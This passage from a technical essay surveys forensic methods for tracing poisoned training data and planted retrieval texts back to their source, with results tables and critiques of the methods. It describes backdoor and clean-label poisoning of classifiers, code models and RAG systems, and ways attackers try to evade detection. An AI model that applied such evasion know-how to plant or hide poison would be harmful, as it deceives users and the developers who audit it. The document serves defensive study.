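Here F is the trained model, ℓ is the usual loss and θ denotes the parameters of the model's last layer. NULL is an invented label that means "no knowledge" and gives every class the same probability, 10% each for the ten classes of CIFAR10. The gradient shows how the last layer would have to change for the model's prediction on x to become uniform in this way.

Shan and colleagues reason that forgetting benign examples moves a model back towards its untrained state, while forgetting poisoned ones moves it towards a state in which the attack fails. The two kinds of example should therefore have different gradients.

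The invented label has another advantage, which the paper doesn't mention: it produces a useful gradient even for poison the model has learned well. In the last layer, the gradient is the product of the layer's input features and the gap between the predicted probabilities and those of the label. Suppose a model with ten classes gives a poisoned stop sign a 99% probability of being a speed-limit sign. The gap for that class is only 0.01 when measured against the dataset's label, so the gradient almost vanishes. NULL assigns each class 10%, which makes the gap 0.89. Because the formula doesn't use the dataset's label, the result is the same whether or not the attacker changed it.

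For models as large as those trained on ImageNet, Shan and colleagues keep a random 1% of the last layer's weights. Keeping 0.1% or 5% instead changed precision and recall by at most 0.2 percentage points in a test on ImageNet.

### One full round

The K-means algorithm then splits the points into two clusters. It picks two centres, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps. Shan and colleagues use a mini-batch version, which does this on small batches and combines the results, so several machines can share the work. Ideally, one cluster contains only innocent examples and the other contains all the poison and some innocent examples.

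To test a cluster D₁, the investigator needs a model that never learned from it. Retraining would take too long, so Shan and colleagues fine-tune the existing model to minimise

Σ ℓ(F(x), NULL) over the examples in D₁ + Σ ℓ(F(x), y) over all the others

The first sum pushes the model towards favouring no label for the examples in D₁. The second, where y is an example's label in the dataset, keeps the model's predictions on the rest of the training data unchanged. Other unlearning methods provide a proof that the data is gone, because privacy laws may require one, but they are slow and work less well as the amount of data to forget grows. An investigator doesn't need this proof, because a model that behaves as if it had forgotten the data is enough.

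Call the fine-tuned model F⁻. The investigator now replays the incident, giving both models the input xₐ and measuring the loss for the wrong label yₐ. The cluster is innocent if

ℓ(F(xₐ), yₐ) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(xₐ), yₐ)

In the CIFAR10 backdoor with the yellow square, the original model had an average loss of 0.09 on the incidents, which corresponds to a probability of about 91% for the wrong label. After unlearning an innocent cluster, the loss fell to 0.02, or about 98%, so the investigator clears that cluster. After unlearning a poisoned cluster, the loss rose to 6.91, or about 0.1%, so that cluster stays under suspicion. A model that gave each of the ten labels a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.3, so unlearning the poison made the wrong label much less likely than a uniform guess would.

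The sentence that introduces this formula in the paper reverses the condition. It calls a cluster innocent if removing it "does not increase the attack confidence level". The correct condition is that removing the cluster does not lower the confidence, as Shan and colleagues write a few lines earlier. A lower loss means higher confidence, and removing the innocent cluster raised the confidence from 91% to 98%. A programmer who followed the reversed sentence would discard the poisoned data as innocent and identify the innocent data as poisoned.

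Confidence can rise because the poison has less competition once the model forgets some of the innocent data. Shan and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised model that fits its data perfectly. Let α be the benign share of the full training set and α⁻ the benign share once D₁ is gone. Let L be the average loss over all inputs that use the attack. Each model is the best possible for its own mixture of data, and combining these two facts gives

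(α − α⁻) × (L(F) − L(F⁻)) ≥ 0

If the loss falls when D₁ is removed, the second factor is positive, so the first can't be negative. The remaining data then has at least as high a share of poison as the full set. This means D₁ was no more poisoned than the data as a whole, though it may still contain some poison. A second proof covers models trained step by step, but it assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which deep networks don't have. The guarantee also concerns an average over incidents, but an investigator has only one. The case for the method therefore rests mainly on experiments, in which the cleared clusters contained only benign data.

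The investigator then splits the examples still under suspicion into new clusters and tests them in the same way. If, for example, 5,000 of 50,000 images are poisoned and the first round clears 30,000 innocent ones, the poisoned share of the suspects rises from a tenth to a quarter. Each test still starts from the original model and the full training set, including the examples already cleared. Tracing the CIFAR10 backdoor took 3.2 rounds on average.

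### Results on nine attacks

Shan and colleagues traced six kinds of attack, three of them on two datasets each. They made ten versions of each attack, with different target labels, and traced 100 successful incidents from each version. The table gives the averages over these 1,000 incidents. Trojan is a backdoor whose trigger the attacker has optimised, while Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew are clean-label attacks without a trigger. VGGFace is a set of photographs of 2,622 people.

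| Attack and dataset | Training examples | Share poisoned | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR10 | 50,000 | 10% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11.2 |
| BadNets, ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 10% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 142.5 |
| Trojan, VGGFace | 2,622,000 | 10% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 208.9 |
| Eyeglasses, photographs of ten people | 762 | 10% | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2.1 |
| Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR10 | 50,000 | 0.01% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19.2 |
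| Bullseye Polytope, ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 0.01% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202.0 |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR10 | 50,000 | 1% | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21.4 |
| Witches' Brew, ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 1% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194.3 |
| Malware backdoor, program files | 600,000 | 1% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 57.7 |

The fifth row is the most impressive, because 0.01% of CIFAR10 is only five images. These images are also harder to separate than the stop signs with squares. When Shan and colleagues plotted the points, the clean-label poison lay in the gaps between groups of benign images. Separating it took 10.7 rounds on average. The losses still differed clearly, at 0.61 originally, 0.39 without an innocent cluster and 8.81 without a poisoned one.

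All the times are for a single graphics processor. Clustering took 83% of the longest run, and spreading the work over five machines shortened that run from 209 minutes to about 50. Both times are short enough for an investigation that begins after an attack.

Most of the poison that the method misses contributed little to the attack, both for Bullseye Polytope and for the eyeglasses photographs. When Shan and colleagues allowed only very small alterations to the poisoned images, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 29.2% of the time and the method found 94.9% of the poison. With the largest alterations, the attack succeeded 97.6% of the time and the method found 99.4%. An altered image that never gets close to the target in the network's internal representation behaves like an ordinary image of its class, so k-means groups it with ordinary images, and the incident doesn't depend on it. Leaving such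 images in the training set does little harm, but a supplier who tried and failed to poison the model could look innocent.

### Why older defences fail at the same task

Shan and colleagues adapted two backdoor defences, Spectral Signature and Neural Cleanse, for comparison. Both worked against the digital image triggers of BadNets and Trojan, with precision between 91% and 99%, but failed on the eyeglasses and malware backdoors. The adapted Neural Cleanse looks for training examples that activate similar neurons to the trigger it has reconstructed, and it failed to reconstruct a trigger for either eyeglasses or malware. Spectral Signature's failure on malware matched what the inventors of that attack had already reported.

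For attacks without a trigger, Shan and colleagues adapted two defences that look for images with unusual internal representations in the network. Precision was between 34% and 58%, and recall between 43% and 80%. They describe this as similar to random guessing, which seems too harsh, because random guesses would have a precision of only 1% if 1% of the dataset were poisoned. The adapted defences would still be a poor basis for an accusation, because around half of the images they flagged were not poisoned.

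### What evasion costs the attacker

Shan and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method. They assumed an attacker who knows the training data, the model's design and the formula for the points, and can change each input value by up to 10%. For each attempt, the table shows the strongest version in which the attack still had some success.

| Attempt | Attack | Attacker's success rate | Investigator's precision |
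|---|---|---|---|
| Making poison resemble benign data | Trojan | 99.5% → 28.3% | 99.5% → 95.9% |
| Making poison resemble benign data | Bullseye Polytope | 86.1% → 8.7% | 98.4% → 95.9% |
| Adding decoy examples | Trojan | 99.8% → 21.0% | 99.8% → 94.1% |
| Adding decoy examples | Bullseye Polytope | 86.1% → 13.1% | 98.4% → 94.3% |
| Splitting poison into two groups | Trojan | 99.8% → 97.1% | 99.8% → 97.3% |

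Disguising the poison and adding decoys both weaken the attack. To teach the model a wrong answer, the poison has to affect the model's parameters differently from benign data, and the method measures this difference. Taking either tactic further reduced the attack's success to zero.

Splitting the poison into two groups hardly weakened the attack, but it did little to evade the method. The groups couldn't move very far apart, probably because they shared a trigger and a target label. Combining two separate backdoors in one input failed for a similar reason, as the poison from both landed in the same region and the method caught it together. Using more poison didn't help much either, since precision stayed above 95% and recall above 92% even when half the training set was poisoned.

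The paper's summary of these tests gives the largest loss of precision or recall as less than 4%, but its results for decoys show a drop of 5.7 percentage points. That is still a small loss, but the inventors were testing their own tool, and a determined attacker may think of something they didn't.

### Where the method stops working

The method needs the complete training data. If an investigator's copy lacks the poisoned examples, the method cannot find them and may wrongly flag clean examples that it fails to rule out. Shan and colleagues also assume that the attacker controls at most half of the data. Each investigation concerns one incident, so poison that someone else planted for a different purpose stays in the training set.

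The method also requires a model that chooses from a fixed list of labels. For such a model, "no knowledge" means equal probabilities for all labels, and the incident has one wrong label whose loss the investigator can compare. A language model instead chooses one token after another and can word the same harmful answer in many ways. An investigator could train it to give all tokens equal probability, but the model would then learn to continue the forgotten document with random word fragments, which might damage the rest of the model.

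Compute is also a problem, because the second sum in the unlearning formula covers nearly the whole training set. This is manageable for an image classifier, but for a large language model even one pass over the pretraining data takes about as much compute as the original training run, and each cluster test would need its own pass.

### Successors for image classifiers

In *PIFC-CLD*, Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues (2026) propose a lighter clustering method for clean-label attacks, without unlearning. They take only the training images of the class that the model wrongly assigned to the incident, because clean-label poison must carry that label. They describe each image by its features just before the last layer, split the images into two clusters with K-means, and measure the incident's distance from each cluster's centre. The nearer cluster should contain the poison, since the attack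 works by placing poison around its target.

They report 99% precision and 95% recall against Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR10, close to what Shan and colleagues achieved on the same attack and dataset. However, they evaluated only this attack, which is the one that best fits their assumption about distance. Because they don't use unlearning, they also don't check whether the misclassification depends on the cluster they identify as poisoned. One cluster will usually be nearer than the other even if the misclassification was an ordinary mistake. They also describe the crucial step inconsistently. In the introduction, they treat the nearer cluster as poisoned, but in the methods section, their decision rule selects the one farther away. The introduction must be right, given how the attack works.

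*PoisonSpot* (Hailemariam and Eshete, 2025) collects its evidence earlier, during training. It records how each training example changes the model's parameters, then flags high-risk examples so that the developer can reject them. It is more a defence than a forensic tool because it works without an incident to investigate, although its records could help an investigator later.

*Checkerboard* (2026) introduces a new clean-label attack and reports that PoisonSpot missed nearly all of the attack's poisoned images and flagged most of the clean ones. Researchers who present a new attack have an incentive to show existing defences failing, so someone else should repeat the test. But their explanation is plausible. They say PoisonSpot assumes that poisoned and clean examples affect training differently enough to tell apart, and that in this attack they don't. Shan and colleagues' method relies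 on a similar assumption. It could check its clusters against an incident, but unlearning a cluster that mixes poisoned and clean data can't separate the two.

*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data* also looks for poison in how examples behave during training. Its method is meant for companies that collect data from many contributors and sell it to developers. The paper criticises existing detectors for depending on reserved clean data and working only on classification tasks.

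### Tracing the fine-tuning data of language models

Developers fine-tune language models on far less text than they use for pretraining, so tracing poisoned fine-tuning data takes less computation. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) studied models that complete programmers' code. An attacker plants files in public code repositories, a developer fine-tunes a model on them, and the model then suggests insecure code, such as a web request that doesn't verify the server's identity. In most of their tests, they mixed 20 poisoned files with 80,000 clean ones.

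Gao and colleagues ran the method of Shan and colleagues as a baseline, and it missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files, depending on the attack. In one typical case it found about 7 of the 20 poisoned files and wrongly flagged 163 clean ones, a precision of around 4%. They explain that backdoored code is written to look benign and doesn't form a separate cluster. The small number of poisoned files is probably not the reason, since 20 in 80,000 (0.025%) is a larger share than in the Bullseye Polytope tests. In describing the baseline, they don't say what they used in place of the "no knowledge" label for a model that writes code, so their adaptation of the method may be partly responsible.

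In their own tool, CodeTracer, a language model reads the insecure completion and writes a structured description of what is unsafe about it. A second model turns code into lists of numbers, which CodeTracer uses to compare the unsafe snippet with every function in the training files. It keeps the 500 most similar files, and the language model then judges whether each one contains the same unsafe behaviour. Tracing one completion takes about 47 seconds and costs 33 cents.

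CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. Once Gao and colleagues removed the files it flagged, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. It remained effective when they increased the number of clean files to eight million, and when they tried to hide poisoned files from the search or mislead the judge.

The reported false positive rates are accurate and near zero, but they make the method look more precise than it is. In the case above, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, a rate of 0.05%. Those 40 files outnumber the poisoned ones two to one, so an investigator who accused the author of every flagged file would be wrong about two thirds of the time. Some of the 40 may contain the same insecure code because an honest programmer wrote it. CodeTracer looks for files that resemble the incident and doesn't test whether the model learned the behaviour from a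 particular file. It would probably be little use against an attack whose poison has nothing visible in common with the incident.

Gao and colleagues rule out gradient methods because developers of large models don't usually store gradients during training. This hinders methods that need a record of the training run, but anyone with the final model and the fine-tuning data can calculate gradients afterwards, as two other teams did.

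Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, argue that gradients over all of a language model's parameters are too noisy because the effect of one example is spread thinly over billions of numbers. Their method, RepT, uses the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. For every training example, RepT takes the representation of the prompt's last token, which summarizes the prompt. It joins this to a gradient that shows how the model's representation would have to change for the model to begin the answer. RepT builds a vector for the incident in the same way and ranks the training examples by the cosine between their vectors and the incident's.

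The tests used three models with seven or eight billion parameters, fine-tuned on a mixture of benign and poisoned instructions. In the backdoor tests, at least 99.7% of the 250 highest-ranked examples were poisoned. For six existing methods, including TracIn and influence functions, the figure was between 4% and 8%, close to what picking at random would give. The gap was smaller when the poison was openly harmful text without a trigger. In that case, at least 90% of the ten examples ranked highest by LESS, an existing method, were poisoned. A phrase that appears in both the incident and the poisoned prompts should affect their representations in similar ways, so the trigger itself may explain much of the backdoor result, and an attack without one would be a harder test.

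Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, show that computation need not be a barrier in fine-tuning. Like Shan and colleagues, they save work by calculating gradients only near the top of the network, here the last four blocks of layers. They also compress the gradients heavily, because they only need to rank examples by influence, not estimate it exactly. This let them process all 939,343 examples of a fine-tuning dataset in about an hour on eight graphics processors.

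Reddy and colleagues then examined models that had learned to write insecure code and, as a side effect, had started giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Nobody had planted such answers in the training data. They ranked 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code by how well their gradients agreed with those of the harmful answers. In one model, a randomly chosen insecure example outranked a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time. In the other, the figure was only 60.4%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

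A ranking like this can be good enough for cleaning a dataset. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of examples that agreed most with unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% harder to trick into harmful replies and largely kept their abilities. The removed examples numbered almost 188,000, and most of them look harmless. A developer can discard them without knowing which ones mattered, but an investigator can't accuse the people who supplied them on the basis of the ranking alone.

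## Why gradient-based tracing fails on hosted models

Almost all the methods described so far start with a gradient, which the customer of a hosted model can't calculate. Calculating one means working backwards through the whole network, which requires the value of every parameter, and the customer can only send text to the provider's servers and get text back. This lack of access is the main obstacle when the poison is in the training data. If the poison is in a retrieval database, gradients with respect to the parameters would miss it even if the provider published the whole model.

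### What the methods need and what a customer gets

Besides the model's parameters, most of the methods need the training data, and some need records that a developer must save during training.

| Method | Access to the model | Records from training | Training data | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Final parameters | None | All | None |
| TracIn and GAS | Parameters at several checkpoints | Checkpoints and step sizes | All examples to be scored | Only for the GAS clean-up |
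| FLForensics | Parameters in the saved rounds | Every client's updates in those rounds | None | None |
| UTrace | Parameters, inside the secure computation | Compressed gradients of all examples | Only while training | None |
| Clustering and unlearning | Final parameters | None | All | One run per cluster tested |
| RepT | Final parameters | None | All fine-tuning data | None |
| *What an OpenAI customer gets* | *Queries only* | *A list of fine-tuning checkpoints* | *The customer's own fine-tuning data* | *Fine-tuning, until January 2027* |

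The last row describes a service that is closing. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model were barred from starting on 7 May 2026. On 2 July, OpenAI also shut out those that hadn't queried a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. From 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to start a new fine-tuning job, though existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. OpenAI's API can list a fine-tuning job's checkpoints, but customers can only query them, and TracIn needs their parameters. Asking each checkpoint the incident question might show when the wrong answer first appeared, but that narrows down the data only if the customer knows which examples the run had used by then.

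Without gradients, a customer could still try to measure the incident's loss using log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. The customer would delete a suspect text, ask again and see how far the loss rises. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, rules this out for the company's strongest models. As of October 2026, developers can't request log-probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works on a problem before answering, to "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't.

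Earlier models with this setting have been unreliable. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tried models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and all returned a log-probability for each generated token. But when one user asked for two or more alternative tokens at each position, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned a server error. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but none from its smaller version. These are users' tests, not official statements, but an investigator who relied on this feature could lose it without notice.

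The alternatives matter because log-probabilities otherwise cover only what the model wrote. If the model answers "Sam Altman" without the suspect text, the customer learns how probable those words were, but learns the probability of "Tim" only if it is among the listed alternatives. To get the probability of a particular wrong answer, the customer usually has to use an open model and hope that the two models behave alike.

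Embeddings, the lists of numbers that a retriever compares, are easier to get because OpenAI sells them to customers who build their own search. *Deprecation notice*, a forum post about upcoming shutdowns, includes a correction that text-embedding-3-small will remain available. With embeddings, a customer can recalculate how similar each text was to the question, which is the only thing a simple retriever uses to rank texts. But to find which words made a planted text so similar, the customer has to change a few words at a time and request a new embedding after each change.

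Some systems use closed models for both retrieval and answers. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) give the example of BARK-PLUG V.2, a campus assistant at the University of Mississippi, in *Who Taught the Lie?*, a second paper by the team that extended poison forensics to RAG. The assistant used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large for retrieval and GPT-3.5-turbo for the answers. OpenAI lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5-turbo. If the assistant still used that model in September, an investigator couldn't replay a September incident in November. An operator with its own copy of a model could keep it for later investigations.

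### Four obstacles that are easy to confuse

Zhang and colleagues explain why they don't use gradients by writing the search for planted texts as an optimisation problem:

minimise, over the choice of P: (1/n) Σ match(LLM(R(qᵢ, K, D without P), qᵢ), tᵢ)

D is the whole database, P is the set of texts to remove, and n is the number of incidents that users have reported. R retrieves the K texts most similar to the question qᵢ. The match function is 1 if the model still gives the reported wrong answer tᵢ, and 0 otherwise. The goal is to find a set of texts whose removal stops the wrong answers. This doesn't uniquely identify the poison, because deleting the entire database would usually bring the sum to zero too, as would deleting just enough planted texts for the genuine ones to outweigh the rest.

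They then consider improving P step by step using the gradient of this sum, an idea they say the method of Shan and colleagues inspired. (Shan and colleagues actually use gradients to arrange training examples as points before clustering them.) Zhang and colleagues reject the idea because the parameters are hidden, retrieval and matching are discrete, and every text in the database would need its own gradient. *Who Taught the Lie?* adds that planted texts don't directly alter the parameters. These obstacles are independent, and some are much more serious than others.

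Gradient-based tracing of training-time poisoning fails when the model's parameters are hidden. A poisoned training example acts through the parameters, so an investigator who can't read them can't directly measure its influence. In a RAG system, the operator can remove this obstacle by switching to an open model, but that alone doesn't let them use TracIn to find the texts planted in the database.

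Full access to the model wouldn't make gradient-based tracing work on retrieval poisoning, because the attack leaves no trace in the parameters. Suppose the provider published every parameter and all the training data of the model that answered "Tim Cook". An investigator could score the training data against this answer, and some documents would come out on top, as in any ranking. They might be articles about Apple, or examples that taught the model to trust the texts it is given, but they wouldn't be the planted texts, because the model never trained on those. *Who Taught the Lie?* makes this point in its list of challenges, but elsewhere it says older methods don't apply because investigators lack access, which suggests that access would have solved the problem.

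The investigator could also treat each database text as a training example and compare its gradient with the incident's, but this would only estimate what the model would learn from the text by training on it. An article debunking the claim that Tim Cook runs OpenAI might score nearly as high as the planted texts.

Retrieval poses a different problem because it is discrete. Suppose the retriever passes on five texts, the best text it leaves out has a similarity of 0.80, and a planted text has a similarity of 0.84. If the planted text's similarity falls to 0.82, it stays among the five and the model may well read the same context. If it falls to 0.79, the text drops out and the answer may change completely. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, so here it is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the cut-off. The same is true of the match function, which jumps from 1 to 0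 when the answer changes.

This formula is discrete, so it has no gradient. A training example is also either in the dataset or not, but Koh and Liang got a gradient by giving it an adjustable weight. An investigator with an open model could weight the retrieved texts in a similar way and replace the match function with the log-probability of the wrong answer, which changes smoothly. Even without a gradient, anyone can test a text by deleting it and asking again.

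Computing time is the weakest of these objections for retrieval poisoning. MS-MARCO, a database both papers use, has 8,841,823 texts. At a tenth of a second per gradient, one processor would take about ten days to process them all. But if the retriever passed only five texts to the model, the other 8.8 million had no effect on that answer. An investigator may also want to check texts ranked just below the top five, since planted texts there could move up once someone deletes the ones above them, but these are still a tiny part of the database. This shortcut doesn't work for pretraining, because every document the model trained on affected its parameters.

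### Gradients with respect to the input

An open model would still help an investigator of retrieval poisoning, because it makes another kind of gradient available. Take a model with one parameter w that predicts w × x for an input x, with the loss (wx − y)². If w is 3, x is 2 and the correct answer y is 5, the prediction is 6 and the loss is 1. The same loss has two gradients:

with respect to the parameter: 2(wx − y) × x = 4

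with respect to the input: 2(wx − y) × w = 6

A gradient can show how the loss would respond to a change in either the model's parameters or its input. TracIn, influence functions and the clustering method use parameter gradients, which suit training-time poisoning because that attack changes the parameters. Retrieval poisoning changes the input instead, so the input gradient is the relevant one.

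Words are discrete, but a language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, and a program can calculate the gradient with respect to those numbers. A single backward pass through the network calculates the gradients for every token in all the retrieved texts. These gradients show where a small change would most affect the probability of the wrong answer.

Attackers already use such gradients. When the attacker knows the retriever, PoisonedRAG adjusts part of each planted text to make it more similar to the target question. *Who Taught the Lie?* tests its tracing tool against attempts to disguise poison with HotFlip, a technique that uses input gradients to choose which characters or tokens to swap. The paper notes that NVIDIA's ChatRTX uses a public retriever, UAE-Large-V1, which an attacker can download and study. An investigator can do the same and calculate which words got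 a planted text retrieved, even if the language model that wrote the answer is closed.

Gradient-based tracing covers only texts that the model read. If the model answers from the top five retrieved texts, a planted text ranked sixth has no effect on the answer, so its gradient is zero, even though it could cause the next wrong answer. Calculating gradients for the answer itself also requires the language model's parameters, which customers of a hosted model don't have.

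### Own weights and data

Who can trace an attack depends on who holds the model and the data. A company that trained its own model can, in principle, use any method designed for that kind of model. With the final parameters and the training data, it can use influence functions, clustering and, if the model is a fine-tuned language model, RepT. TracIn and GAS also require saved checkpoints. A company that deleted its training data to save space has lost the evidence, unless it stored the gradients, as UTrace does.

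Large AI providers have the access they need for gradient-based tracing of their own models. Their obstacle is the compute required to calculate gradients over an entire pretraining dataset.

### Open weights with unknown data

Many developers download a model whose parameters are public but whose training data isn't. They can calculate the incident's gradient but have no training examples to compare it with. They could collect likely candidates from the web and rank them, but a page with a high score might never have been in the training set. If they find a trigger, they can try to remove the backdoor by further training, but this won't reveal where the poison came from.

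A few developers publish the training data as well. The Allen Institute for AI does this for its OLMo models, and in 2025 it released OLMoTrace, a tool that finds the longest stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data. The tool keeps the longer and more unusual ones, then shows the user the documents that contain them, with the most relevant first.

The program finds a phrase in trillions of tokens of training text within seconds because its makers sorted the data in advance. Their index orders every position in the text by the words that follow it, much as a dictionary orders words by their letters. The program checks the middle of the list, keeps the half that must contain the phrase, and repeats the process on that half. Searching a list of four trillion positions takes about 42 steps.

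OLMoTrace doesn't need gradients, but a match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, and its makers warn users not to read it that way. If a false claim appears in 3,000 documents, the model may have learned it from any combination of them. It may also have produced a common sentence without having memorised it. Even if only one document matches, showing that it affected the answer would require training the model without it.

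Poison can also work without sharing any text with the answer. For example, the documents that Souly and colleagues planted taught the model to produce new random gibberish, so a search for that gibberish would probably find no long match. Here, the investigator should search for phrases from the user's question instead. An odd phrase that appears in 250 documents, followed by nonsense each time, would be a strong lead.

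An investigator could then strengthen the case by training two small models, one with the suspect documents and one without, and checking whether only the first develops the backdoor. Small models could be used because Souly and colleagues found that theirs needed about as many poisoned documents as their large ones. A positive result would show that the documents can cause the behaviour, though it wouldn't prove that they caused it in the large model.

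### Poison in a provider's pretraining data

If the poison is in the pretraining data of a hosted model, the customer has neither the parameters nor the data. The customer can still repeat the query without retrieved texts, stored memories or their own instructions. If the model gives the same wrong answer, the customer's database isn't needed to explain it.

This test can't distinguish poison from an ordinary mistake. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar check, in which they remove the traced texts and ask the question again. If the wrong answer remains, they conclude that no attack caused it. That conclusion is too strong, because someone may have poisoned the model's training data, or the tool may have missed some planted texts.

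Only the provider can investigate further. It could build a private version of OLMoTrace's index to find suspect documents, then calculate gradients for those alone, which would take far less compute than scoring everything. But a search by wording can miss poison that has no words in common with the incident. The customer would also have to trust the provider's findings, because nobody outside the company could check them.

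The customer can still look for the poison indirectly, by searching public data. Model developers take much of their text from the same public web, so a page that poisoned a closed model may also be in a published dataset. Searching such a dataset for the suspected trigger takes little compute. A suspicious page is worth reporting to the provider, although finding it doesn't show that the provider trained on it.

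### A customer's data fine-tuned on a provider's model

When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, the provider has both the parameters and a copy of the fine-tuning data, while the customer has only the data. The provider could calculate the scores itself and return one for each example without revealing the parameters. Without those scores, the customer can search the data for examples that resemble the incident, as CodeTracer does for insecure code, but resemblance alone doesn't show what the model learned from.

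The most direct test is to fine-tune again without some of the data. If the data came from ten suppliers, the customer trains ten models, each without one supplier's data, and asks each model the question from the incident. If the wrong answer disappears in only one model, the data left out of that model was probably necessary to produce the answer. The customer should also repeat the run with all the data, because two runs on the same examples can behave differently.

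OpenAI's customers have limited time left to investigate an incident on the original fine-tuned model. A user in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* writes that ordinary supervised fine-tuning was available only for versions of GPT-4.1. OpenAI lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of the smallest of these, GPT-4.1 nano. After that date, customers won't even be able to replay an incident on those models.

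The customer can instead use an open model as a substitute, first fine-tuning it on all the same data to see whether it reproduces the incident. If it doesn't, it can't help explain the incident. The reason may be that the two models started with different knowledge or safety training, or that the fine-tuning settings differed. If it does reproduce the incident, the customer can use its visible parameters to apply any of the gradient methods for fine-tuned language models, such as RepT.

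The result still applies to the substitute model, which may have learned the behaviour from different examples than the hosted model did. If the provider still offers fine-tuning, the customer can check the result by fine-tuning the hosted model again without the suspect examples. This takes one run on the provider's model instead of one for each supplier.

Leaving out one supplier at a time has a more basic weakness, whichever model the customer uses. Suppose five of ten suppliers each deliver 100 poisoned examples, and the model learns the backdoor from 250 or more. Removing any one of the five leaves 400 poisoned examples, so the backdoor still works and the test clears every supplier. Training on one supplier's data at a time also fails, because 100 examples are too few for the model to learn the backdoor. Rose and colleagues ran an unlearning method on one data owner at a time, and it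 failed in much the same way against one attack once four owners shared the poison.

Leaving out several suppliers at once works better. In the same example, the customer could train each model on data from five randomly chosen suppliers. A model will have the backdoor if at least three of its five suppliers are malicious. Runs that include a given malicious supplier produce the backdoor 64% of the time, compared with 36% for runs that include a given innocent supplier. After a hundred runs, each supplier will have been included in about fifty, enough that chance should rarely hide a difference this large.

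A hundred fine-tuning runs may be affordable on a small open model but not on a large one. The customer also has to choose how many suppliers' data to include in each run. If each run used data from only two of the ten, no model would be trained on as many as 250 poisoned examples, and again no supplier would appear responsible.

### A hosted model with the customer's own database

In this case the customer is in a better position than the provider because it can read, delete and restore every text in the database, while the provider normally sees only the texts that arrive with each question. If the provider also runs the search, for example by letting the model consult the web, the customer loses this advantage and may see only the links the model cites.

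The customer can't use the original clustering method because it relies on gradients. In both papers, the same team adapted the method to RAG as a comparison for its own tools, but the two adaptations differ considerably.

In the first paper, Zhang and colleagues present a tool called PoiFor. It has a language model sort the texts retrieved for a question into two groups, then gives each group to the model separately and flags the one that produces the wrong answer. PoiFor classified between 66.6% and 100% of texts correctly. It scored at least 97.8% on all three databases when the planted texts contained an instruction to give the attacker's answer. It never scored above 83.1% against two versions of PoisonedRAG, whose texts only state something false.

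The version in *Who Taught the Lie?*, called PFDNN, uses a small open model to turn each text into numbers and splits the texts with K-means. It flags the cluster whose texts are most similar to the wrong answer, without querying the RAG system's language model. For six of the nine attacks, it wrongly flagged 44% to 55% of genuine texts on the Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA databases. It did better against the other three attacks, which were designed to make the model refuse to answer, probably because a planted refusal has little in common with genuine texts on the subject.

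The team tested both adaptations against the version of PoisonedRAG in which the attacker doesn't know the retriever:

| Database | Adaptation | Texts classified correctly | Genuine texts wrongly flagged | Poisoned texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | PoiFor | 83.1% | 2.2% | 31.5% |
| NQ | PFDNN | 72% | 48% | 1% |
| HotpotQA | PoiFor | 75.5% | 19.6% | 29.5% |
| HotpotQA | PFDNN | 56% | 55% | 9% |

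The papers used different retrievers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the adaptations clearly make different mistakes. PoiFor misses about 30% of the poison. The attacker planted five texts per question and the retriever returned five, so most or all of the retrieved texts could be poison. Any split into two groups is then likely to put some poison in each, and PoiFor flags only one group. PFDNN finds nearly all the poison but also flags about half of the genuine texts. It groups texts by meaning, and a true text about OpenAI's chief executive has much the same subject as a false one.

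PFDNN scored 56% accuracy on HotpotQA. A baseline that flagged no texts scored 77%, because about 77% of the texts were genuine. Only about a third of the texts PFDNN flagged were poisoned, so an operator who deleted them all would lose about two genuine texts for every poisoned one.

None of this shows that the method of Shan and colleagues works badly, because both adaptations leave out its main steps. They don't compare texts by how the model would change if it forgot them, they don't keep splitting the suspects over several rounds, and PFDNN doesn't rerun the incident. In a closer adaptation, the investigator could delete one cluster of texts from the database, let the retriever fill the empty places, and ask the question again, which takes a single query. Deleting the cluster is immediate and exact, whereas unlearning a cluster of training examples is slow and approximate.

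## Finding poisoned texts in a retrieval database by querying alone

Deleting a text and asking the question again takes one query, but the investigator first has to decide which of several million texts to delete. Examining all of them would take a long time and produce far too many false alarms.

Take the Natural Questions database, with 2,681,468 texts, and suppose five of them are poisoned. A test finds all five but has a false positive rate of 1%. On the whole database it flags

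0.01 × 2,681,463 ≈ 26,800 benign texts

Only about one flagged text in 5,400 is then poisoned. Now give the same test just ten candidates, five of them poisoned. It flags

0.01 × 5 = 0.05 benign texts

on average, or one in every twenty investigations. To do equally well on the full database, it would need a false positive rate of about one in 54 million.

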